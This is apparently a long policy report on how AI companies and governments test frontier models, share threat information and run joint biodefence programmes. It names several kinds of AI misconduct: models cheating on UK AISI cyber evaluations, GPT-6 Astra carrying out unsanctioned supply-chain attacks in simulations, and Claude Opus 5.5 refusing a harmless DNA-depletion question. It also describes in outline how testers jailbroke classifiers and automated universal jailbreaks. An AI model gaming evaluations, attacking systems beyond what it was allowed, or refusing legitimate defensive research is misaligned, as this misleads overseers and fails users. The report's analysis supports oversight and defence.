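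The testers found ways to mislead the classifiers about what was going on in a conversation and ways to disguise harmful content. Anthropic patched some of these and improved its detection of others. They also found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because blocking that particular attack would probably have left related ones working. The government teams also built a system that automatically turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using this system to improve its defences when it published the account. The teams also questioned how much evidence Anthropic needed for its assumptions about attackers and how quickly it could respond to a new threat.

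Both companies say testing works better when testers have deep access and test repeatedly. OpenAI writes that ongoing work can yield more than one-off evaluations before a release. Anthropic kept daily contact with the testers during critical periods and found that people who knew its systems well uncovered more complex flaws. It also pays members of the public to report weaknesses. It says this brings in many varied reports, but that specialist teams are better at finding subtle problems.

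Both accounts describe a success, which both companies had an interest in reporting. Neither gives the number of attacks that worked before and after the fixes, so an outsider can't calculate how much safer the products became. In CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI security, said that commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release. But in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Safeguards probably improved in 2025, but skilled government testers could still break through them.

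### Evaluations published in 2026

UK AISI has published the most detailed results on American models, mostly about hacking. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April. The institute first used capture-the-flag challenges, which require a model to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

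Because each challenge tests a particular skill and a real attack combines many, UK AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial machinery.

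The simulated networks had no defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms. UK AISI concludes that the model can attack small, poorly defended company networks once it has a way in, but that the results don't show whether it could beat good defences. The figures could be too low, because performance was still rising when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process. Cheating could also make them misleading. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a success doesn't always demonstrate the skill the test was designed to measure.

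Repeated tests also let UK AISI track how fast models are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. The institute says it tracks this to help governments prepare. A government that relied on the November estimate would have had much less time to prepare than it expected.

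CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on June 16. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but in hacking it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. UK AISI similarly estimated that recent open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In July the two agencies jointly found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models.

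If this gap holds, safeguards on a closed model keep its level of hacking ability from the public for perhaps half a year. After that, people can get similar ability from a model whose safeguards they can remove. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 assessment July 8, about three weeks after anyone could download the model, so no fix it might have suggested would have reached the copies already in use.

The agencies have published much less about biology. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on two studies. One tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. The other tested whether leaving dangerous material out of a protein model's training data makes the model safer, and found that this filtering works but that retraining may undo its effect. Neither study measures how much a new chatbot would help a would-be attacker. The agencies have a good reason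 to publish little, since a detailed account of the information a model can provide could help someone plan an attack. But this means the public has to rely mainly on developers' system cards for evidence about pre-release biological testing.

### When "tested by government" means less than it seems

A test may be too short to reveal some risks. UK AISI and OpenAI worked together for about three months in 2025, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices took eight weeks, not counting data analysis. A 30-day review window would be too short for either. In a week or two, testers can run question sets and practice attacks, try known jailbreaks and look for new ones. They are unlikely to learn much about uplift or find flaws that need several rounds of testing and repair. If they report finding no serious problem, readers need to know how long they tested.

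A model may also change after it is tested. In May 2026, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, about a month after testing the first. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The April finding that Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower was accurate for the version tested, but not for the newer version with the same name.

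Safeguards also change, sometimes for the better. After Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI was right to retest after the change, but this account of its verdict comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot judge what "extraordinarily strong" means without CAISI's test results.

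Testers often examine a configuration that customers never get. Civil Service World reports that neither Mythos 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was commercially available in the form that UK AISI used in July. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it doesn't show how well the public version is protected. To be useful, a claim of government testing would need to include the version, the date and the safeguards in place, because "Tested by CAISI" could describe anything from a helpful-only prototype to the finished product.

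The public terms don't oblige a company to act on a bad test result. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers. In 2025 the companies still fixed many of the problems that testers reported. OpenAI writes that some of UK AISI's reports led to changes, but doesn't say whether all of them did.

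OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. In a separate safety overview, the company said its own tests had found the model much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions while browsing or working on a computer. On September 28, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings could be right, since they concern different situations. OpenAI had revised the system card on September 9 to warn that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove a model reliable in other settings.

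UK AISI's announcement doesn't say whether the institute had this result before the release. Either OpenAI was free to go ahead despite the result, or any testing before release missed the problem. The public learned about the problem more than three weeks after OpenAI published the system card.

A company can also decline testing altogether. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. The Cabinet Office said that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic, but the institute had lost the chance to test the model when its findings could most easily have changed it. It had tested the previous model only weeks before, and that model had misbehaved badly enough that a check on its successor would have been especially useful. Anthropic's June promises of early access were to the US government,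 so they gave the UK no claim to early access.

Finally, a company may use a model heavily before releasing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a safety test that drew on records of employees using an unfinished version of GPT-5.5 for coding. Most of the misbehaviour it found was minor, and none reached the highest level of severity. But a model that works on a developer's own code could do serious damage there, even if it is never released. UK AISI wrote in October 2026 that risks are now "emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

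NIST says that CAISI has evaluated advanced models that remain unreleased, and UK AISI has tested the monitors that frontier companies use internally. However, the 2024 agreements, as NIST announced them, give CAISI access to major new models before and after "their public release". It isn't clear that those terms would ever require a company to give CAISI access to its strongest model if it kept that model for staff use only.

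## Sharing classified and sensitive threat information

Testing a model gives companies and governments only some of the information they need from each other. They have to share the rest separately, and they often have good reasons not to.

### Four kinds of information and what blocks them

Governments could tell companies what they know about would-be attackers, but secrecy makes this difficult. Vetting people takes a long time, and Hersman expects the pool of cleared company staff to stay small and limited to US citizens. Officials can write a "tear line" version of a secret report, which omits the most sensitive details so that more people are allowed to read it, but a safeguard designer may need those details.

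Companies could tell governments what their tests have found, but such results are usually trade secrets, and a bad one may lead officials to restrict the product. Developers have had more reason to worry about this since the takedown of Mythos and Fable 5 in June 2026. Hersman also points out that export control laws restrict sharing information that could help someone build a weapon, and that a company that passes on a controlled finding can face civil penalties or prosecution. Its lawyers may well prefer that it keep quiet. A company might also fear that documents it gives an agency will be made public under freedom of information law.

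Companies could also report users who seem to be planning an attack. The main obstacle is privacy. Most conversations that look suspicious are harmless, so a company that reported freely would refer many students and researchers to the police. Companies have mostly kept the right to decide whether to report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), assesses twelve developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks. In February 2025 xAI committed in its policy to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but by August it had changed the wording to "we may notify".

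Companies could also warn each other about jailbreaks and dangerous customers. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and a customer banned by one company can quickly open an account with a rival. But exchanging information with rivals can raise concerns under competition law. A useful description of a jailbreak may also reveal how a product works, and a company that wrongly names a customer as dangerous could be sued.

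### A classifier built on nuclear secrets

The best-documented safeguard built on secret knowledge concerns nuclear weapons. Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in April 2024, when the agency's specialists started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. After a year of tests, the two began building a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They announced it in August 2025.

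According to Anthropic, the NNSA could not share its secrets with the company, which did not want to share its users' conversations. So the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, or signs that a conversation is about weapons development, at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It then took example prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

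The artificial prompts made the exchange possible because the NNSA could mark an answer as right or wrong without having to explain the weapons physics behind its judgment or see a real user's conversation. But the test was somewhat artificial. The classifier and the test prompts both derive from the NNSA's material, so a good score mainly shows that the classifier had learned to apply the NNSA's judgment to clear cases. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts for both training and testing. If the same prompts served both purposes, the published figures probably overstate the classifier's performance.

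The classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic took the absence of false positives to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate study or research.

That is more than the test can support. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is r. The chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless cases is then

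(1 − r)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So after a perfect score on n cases, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. If n is 300, the rate could be as high as 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

The actual limit is looser, because 300 is roughly the size of the whole test. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that it used more than 300 synthetic prompts, and most of them must have been harmful. If h is the harmful share, the published figures require that

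0.948h + 1.00(1 − h) = 0.962

which gives h ≈ 0.73. That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts in 300, and a limit of nearly 4%, or about 37,500 false alarms per million. The true rate may be far lower. The test was just too small to show it.

False alarms matter so much because real attempts are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a million conversations about nuclear topics include 20 real attempts to get weapons help. The classifier would catch about 19 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so a reviewer would have to read more than 500 harmless conversations for each real attempt it caught.

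Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly labelled these conversations harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a small but useful check, since nobody had written those queries to suit the classifier. Anthropic's announcement gives no error rates for real traffic.

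Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater", according to the institute. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to guard. Anthropic argues that models are becoming more capable and that it needs to watch whether they can supply dangerous technical knowledge. The two positions are compatible if the classifier is a precaution against later models. They conflict over whether a model could piece together something dangerous from public physics, which only people with clearance could judge.

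Khlaaf has also objected to private companies getting any access to sensitive state data. According to Anthropic, the NNSA kept its classified information and gave the company only a list of warning signs it was permitted to see, which partly answers this objection. This is much safer than giving a company's engineers the underlying secrets. But anyone who reads the list still learns something about what worries the government, and Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

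The partnership also depended on politics. Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that in March 2026 the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic because President Trump had ordered agencies to "immediately cease" working with the company's technology. The dispute was unrelated to the classifier's performance.

### What carries over to biology

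The same procedure could be used for biology almost unchanged. Government biologists could write a list of indicators that omits their most sensitive knowledge, a developer could generate artificial conversations from the list, and the biologists could check the labels. None of this requires a new institution or a change in the law, so the lack of an equally well-documented biological example is surprising.

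The numbers would probably be worse for biology. A student who asks about reactors rarely needs information specific to weapon design, so a classifier can tell harmless nuclear questions from dangerous ones fairly easily. This is much harder in biology because so much ordinary research is dual-use. Researchers also use models for biology all the time, while Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a biologist who had 20 relevant conversations each working day would be wrongly flagged about once a week.

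Labelling is a deeper problem. Everyone accepted the NNSA's judgement of which artificial prompts were concerning, but biologists may disagree about whether a question is dangerous, much as the specialists who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 disagreed about how much help it gave. If two competent reviewers label the same conversations differently, a figure such as 96% accuracy shows only how often the classifier agrees with one of them.

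Secrecy is also harder to manage for biological threats. A list of nuclear indicators can be useful even if it is fairly general, but a biological list might have to name the particular steps or materials that matter, which would make the list itself dangerous. Officials could keep the list classified, test the developer's classifier themselves and share only the scores, but the developer would then have to guess why its system had failed.

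A biological version would probably have to rely less on single conversations. Anthropic's experience with the Middle East news suggests that context helps. A reviewer could consider a pattern of questions over several weeks and whether the user works at a known laboratory. That would cut false alarms, but it would also reduce privacy, because someone would have to keep and connect records about people, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

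### Warnings between rival companies

AI companies have made the most progress on sharing information with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models are not included.

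The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers: flaws in models (including jailbreaks), threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. None clearly covers a customer who asks worrying questions without attacking anything. A company might therefore share the jailbreak that such a customer used and say nothing about the customer.

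Members may use the information they receive only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations or planning for incidents. This restriction is sensible because it reassures companies that rivals won't use their warnings as a source of commercial ideas, and lawyers can cite it to a competition authority.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use questions in biology and cybersecurity. These datasets could help with the labelling problem by giving the six companies the same examples to discuss, even if they disagree on the labels. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements at its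 member firms, but it doesn't describe any of them or say how many warnings members have sent, so readers can't tell whether members exchange warnings every week or once a year.

Governments are still mostly outside the arrangement. The Forum's founding mandate includes sharing information with them, but in May 2026 it was only exploring how. Its main worry is that voluntary sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, will turn into incident reporting, in which a company must tell an authority about a specific event. The Forum argues that if joining a sharing group could trigger a legal duty to report, companies will rationally share less.

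The argument is probably right about how companies behave, and it also suits the Forum's members, which would have to do the reporting. Voluntary channels work well for near misses and early signs, which no law could define precisely, but they are weakest for the events that would most embarrass a company. The Forum accepts formal reporting of serious incidents if they are narrowly defined, so the disagreement is mainly over where to set the threshold.

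### What companies promised and what they can show

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. One commitment was to share information with governments and other companies about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every item, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

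| What the company could show | Companies that met the standard |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

The perfect score in the first row means very little, because every company earned it by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members shared non-public information with the government through it. The two companies in the last row are OpenAI and Anthropic, which qualified because their 2024 agreements gave the institute access to their models.

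These scores predate the Forum's March 2025 agreement, and CAISI's 2026 agreements would presumably add Google and Microsoft to the last row. The scores also measure disclosure, so a company that briefed officials privately every month would have scored zero, even though the companies never promised to publish what they did, except in one commitment on public reporting. But a public promise does little to constrain companies if the public can't check it, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a way to verify them.

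Stelling and colleagues scored the written promises of twelve AI developers. On sharing information with peers and governments, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each got 90% because they said what they would share and with whom. Amazon got 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. Seven of the twelve got 25% or less, usually because they wrote that they "may" or "aim to" share. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score may no longer hold.

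OpenAI scored only 10%, for mentioning work with governments and industry without specifying any information it would share. Yet it was one of the two companies for which the other study found evidence of sharing with government, and it gave UK AISI extensive access in 2025. OpenAI evidently does more than it has promised, but it could stop at any time without breaking its commitment.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

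Companies that defend computer networks had many of the same fears a decade earlier. Lawfare recounts that before 2015, general counsels in almost every sector warned against sharing information about attacks because it might expose their companies to lawsuits or competition claims. These fears limited sharing, even though some had little basis in actual risk.

Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, which is distinct from the agency CISA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) sets out its main provisions. Companies may share information about cyber threats with each other and with the federal government, with protection from liability and competition law. Federal and state disclosure laws don't apply to what they share. In return, they must remove personal information. Agencies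 must have procedures for sharing what they know, including classified material. Sharing is voluntary for companies. The Act's text, published by GovInfo, gives agencies no power to demand information from a company or to make a contract conditional on sharing it.

Much of the sharing is automated. The Department of Homeland Security runs a system that sends out indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious website. Participants connect the system directly to their security equipment. The government supplies most of the indicators.

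Legal protection has not led companies to share a lot of information. The law firm Wiley's *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* gives several reasons for the scheme's underuse: companies still worry about liability, the Act covers a narrow range of information, agencies share little in return, and much of what circulates is of low value. Anyone designing a similar scheme for AI should take all of these problems seriously, since more legal protection would solve only the first.

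It is uncertain how far the Act covers AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Act would fairly clearly cover a report that hackers are using a model to break into hospitals, but probably not a report that a customer is asking how to make a pathogen, because that isn't a sign of an attack on a computer system. The Act's protections are therefore likely to be weakest for biological threats, where companies have the least experience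 of sharing information.

The Act's original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and revived it for short periods. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap funding package in September 2026 moved the Act's expiry to December 11. House lawmakers introduced another stopgap on December 8, which would extend the Act to March 19, 2027, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

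Hardly anyone opposes the Act's main provisions. The Trump administration wants to renew it unchanged, and 35 business groups asked Congress in November for a ten-year extension, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, won't accept a long extension without new limits on officials who pressure social media companies over speech, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to become the committee's chair. She has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal, so the deadlock may soon end.

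Daniel said in October that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is weak evidence that companies could manage without the Act, because the lapses were brief and companies had good reason to expect Congress to renew it.

### Proposals for a fusion centre

Hersman's July 2026 proposal is the most detailed plan for bringing these kinds of information together. She wants an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body in which cleared staff from companies and government would combine secret intelligence with what developers see on their own systems. She models it on the National Counterterrorism Center, which pools information from American intelligence agencies. The centre would start with biology, where it would assess threats, run classified evaluations of AI models, receive companies' reports of suspicious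 behaviour, and advise on whether dual-use data is safe to publish.

Much of the plan addresses the obstacles to sharing. A core group would hold full clearances, and the centre would give other experts one-time briefings on particular secrets when they needed them. Companies would supply suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and test findings, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. To ease concerns about competition law, the centre would combine the companies' anonymised data internally so that rivals never exchanged it directly. Liability protections would resemble those of the 2015 Act. Some of the export control problems might need new legislation.

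Hersman also describes three related proposals, which ask for less or leave more open:

- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes that the government designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". That could presumably be an existing office. It also suggests a reserve corps of experts whom the government would vet in advance and call up when needed, an idea that Hersman borrows as a possible way to staff her centre.
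- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the case for giving frontier developers national security intelligence. This concerns chiefly what the state tells companies.
- The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, recommends expanding the sharing of AI information with industry.

A designated office would be quicker and cheaper to set up than a new centre, and might be enough for unclassified warnings. Hersman replies that existing bodies lack the legal authority, classified computers and cleared staff to handle intelligence. That argument is stronger for biology than for cyber threats, so she seems right to begin with biology, even though it is the harder subject.

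The least convincing part of Hersman's plan is its firewall, which would stop the government from using what companies share for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and would keep the centre separate from domestic police work. Companies would share more on those terms, but the centre is also meant to respond quickly to misuse. If a developer reported a customer who seemed close to making a weapon, somebody would have to tell the police. If a classified test found that a model could supply a missing step in making a weapon, officials could hardly be expected to leave the model on sale. It would be easier for the government to keep a narrower promise not to penalise a company for what it disclosed in good faith, while remaining free to act against the danger itself.

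## Joint programmes for biological defence

AI companies and governments test models and share threat information mainly to limit the help attackers can get from models. They also run joint programmes that use models for defence. In biology, these programmes aim to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster.

These programmes would be worth having even if every safeguard on AI models failed. A vaccine protects people however the attacker learned to make the pathogen. It also protects them from natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, which AI safeguards cannot prevent. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) predicts that models' biological abilities will keep spreading, and argues that trusted partners should build defences before less responsible people have similar tools. Harvard's Belfer Center writes that public health systems often identify a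 threat only after it has begun to spread, and that AI-assisted monitoring could shorten the delay.

Biological defences take time to develop, though. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even if it meets that target, people would go more than three months without a vaccine, so safeguards would still matter.

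### When safeguards block defenders

Because so much biology is dual-use, safeguards can also block people who are working on defence.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a blog post by the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, gives an example. They asked six models to explain a method for clearing human DNA out of patient samples, which makes it easier to find an infection by sequencing what remains. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, and so did all four open-weight models. Quick, an expert molecular biologist, gave the two best answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. One of the two best, from a DeepSeek model, cost five cents.

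Quick wrote the only question and also graded the answers. The test still shows that this refusal protected nobody, since anyone Claude turned away could get a good answer elsewhere for almost nothing. The refusal did hinder work on early detection. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list this kind of sequencing in National Health Service hospitals among the successes of Britain's biosecurity strategy.

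Constantinides and Quick also found Claude's refusals erratic. In one week, Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

Developers usually offer trusted access to people they have vetted. This works better for a national laboratory, which has staff to fill in the forms, than for a small hospital team that learns mid-project that it needs permission.

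### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for life-science research, in April 2026. In May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives defenders access to the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two routes to access. Developers of defensive tools can apply from anywhere in the world, and OpenAI pays for accepted developers' use of the model. Selected agencies of the US government and its allies can request access for approved public health and biodefence work.

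Users can work on forecasts of how an outbreak will spread, threat detection, vaccines, treatments, and measures such as better masks and cleaner air. OpenAI excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that could make them more harmful.

The first users of OpenAI's model include CEPI and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which uses AI to help design and evaluate potential treatments. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to build the model into a system for engineering proteins. OpenAI's launch announcement describes what these organisations hope to do, so it is not evidence that the model helps them.

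OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applications from universities, non-profits, government-affiliated teams, and small and mid-sized companies. Applicants must explain the problem, why AI would help, what success would look like and how they will share results. They also answer questions about biosecurity and access control. OpenAI reviews the applications itself. It gives rejected applicants no detailed feedback, but they can revise and reapply. OpenAI describes what makes a strong proposal but sets no standard that a rejected team could use to challenge the decision.

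OpenAI has a separate scheme, with more specific terms, for biologists who want to use its general models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to prove their identity and affiliation, make someone responsible for monitoring misuse by insiders, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access "in its sole discretion", without a refund, and can change the terms by posting an update. These terms are reasonable when OpenAI barely knows the customer, but they would alarm a national laboratory in the middle of an outbreak. OpenAI's biodefence plan likewise says the company should be able to narrow or revoke trusted access "as circumstances change".

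### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab, which Britain announced on October 24, 2026, will rely partly on Rosalind Biodefense. The Cabinet Office calls the lab the first organisation in the world dedicated to strengthening biosecurity with frontier AI. Its first tasks are to improve the early detection of new threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. They don't include testing how dangerous AI models are, which UK AISI already does.

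The lab belongs to a National AI Biosecurity Initiative that also includes the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) reports that the initiative is the largest programme in the government's October AI package. The lab gets £100 million of the initiative's £165 million. The rest is for developing countermeasures against pathogens, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026).

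The lab will also work with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which decides whether medicines can go on sale in Britain. The two will prepare together for health emergencies, and the lab will inform the regulation of medicines designed by AI.

Even if a very good model helps the lab find a promising vaccine, other people will have to test and manufacture it. Britain has been building up this capacity separately. The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* records the opening of Moderna's vaccine manufacturing centre at Harwell, and the government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes a billion-pound investment in the centres that the lab will support.

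The lab will be an independent, non-profit organisation. The Cabinet Office compares it to UK AISI, mainly in how it will recruit technical staff and how quickly it can act. UK AISI is part of a government department, so a minister answers to Parliament for what it does. The lab's greater distance from ministers might protect its research from political pressure, but could also make it harder for Parliament to hold anyone responsible for a failure.

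### What the companies' contributions are worth

| Contributor | Contribution | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | Public funding | £100 million |
| OpenAI | Computing and model credits, with trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense | £100 million |
| Anthropic | Model credits, trusted access and dedicated technical support | Up to £100 million |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration and possibly trusted access | None given |
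| Basecamp Research | Access to its AI models of biology, and technical expertise | None given |

The government describes this as backing of up to £300 million, but Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies' share is in credits, not cash. Credits are prepaid use of a company's models or computers, so the lab can't use them to pay a virologist, buy a sequencing machine or run a clinical trial. OpenAI itself writes that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. The money for these will have to come from the government's £100 million or from philanthropists the Cabinet Office hopes to attract.

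A £100 million credit presumably covers £100 million of use at the company's list prices. Providing it probably costs the company less, because list prices normally include a profit margin. The credit may also be worth less than £100 million to the lab. Suppose the lab would have spent only £30 million on the company's models if it had received £100 million in cash. The first £30 million of credit then saves the lab £30 million. The remaining £70 million of credit has some value to the lab, but less than £70 million, because the lab would rather have spent that money on staff or equipment.

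Opus 5's literature review in the blog test took seven minutes and cost $2.15. At October's exchange rate, £100 million of credit would pay for about 62 million such reviews. The lab could use Anthropic's full contribution only by running very large automated projects, such as having agents analyse sequencing data from hospitals across the country. If it doesn't find enough of these projects, it may use much less than the "up to £100 million" on offer.

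Trusted access could be worth more than the credits, because a government with enough money can buy more computing but not help that a company refuses to sell. However, Rosalind Biodefense already offers free use of GPT-Rosalind to qualified teams anywhere, so the lab might have received some of OpenAI's contribution without a special agreement, though probably on a much smaller scale.

The value of the credits also depends on prices the companies set. A September update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) says the model's published pricing would take effect on October 5, less than three weeks before Britain announced the lab. If OpenAI later halved its prices, the same credits would buy twice as much work. The Cabinet Office doesn't say whether the credits expire.

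How long the credits last will depend on how much the lab uses them. If 100 scientists each used £1,000 of credits a day for 220 days a year, they would use £22 million a year, and OpenAI's contribution would last about four and a half years. If they used five times as much, it would last less than a year.

When the credits run out, the lab will have to pay, ask for more credits, switch to another supplier or stop the work. If it had spent months checking that an outbreak detection system worked reliably with one company's model, switching would mean repeating the checks with another, and the company would know this when negotiating a price. The lab may have to repeat some checks even if it stays with the same supplier, because developers often replace their models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for example, came out six days after the lab was announced.

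A government could also cut off the lab's access, whatever the lab or its suppliers want. In June 2026 the US government forced Mythos and Fable 5 offline, and users had no access for 18 days. The British government could reduce these risks by agreeing future prices now and requiring the lab to make sure its most important systems also work with a second model. An open-weight model would be a good choice because the lab could run it on its own computers, and no company or foreign government could switch it off. The blog test suggests that open-weight models are already good enough for some of the work.

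Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models of biology, could make the lab less dependent on its two main donors. Basecamp has promised access to its models. DeepMind's scientists will collaborate on research, but DeepMind has said only that it "will look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and its specialised science models. DeepMind also has a bioresilience programme with its sister company Isomorphic Labs. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that DeepMind has built more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups.

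### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer has asked for and who the customer is before they ship anything. This screening gives the public some protection if an AI model's safeguards fail, because dangerous advice is less useful to someone who can't get the materials.

Suppliers see only the orders they receive. AI companies, which see what people ask their models, and intelligence agencies could help suppliers screen those orders better.

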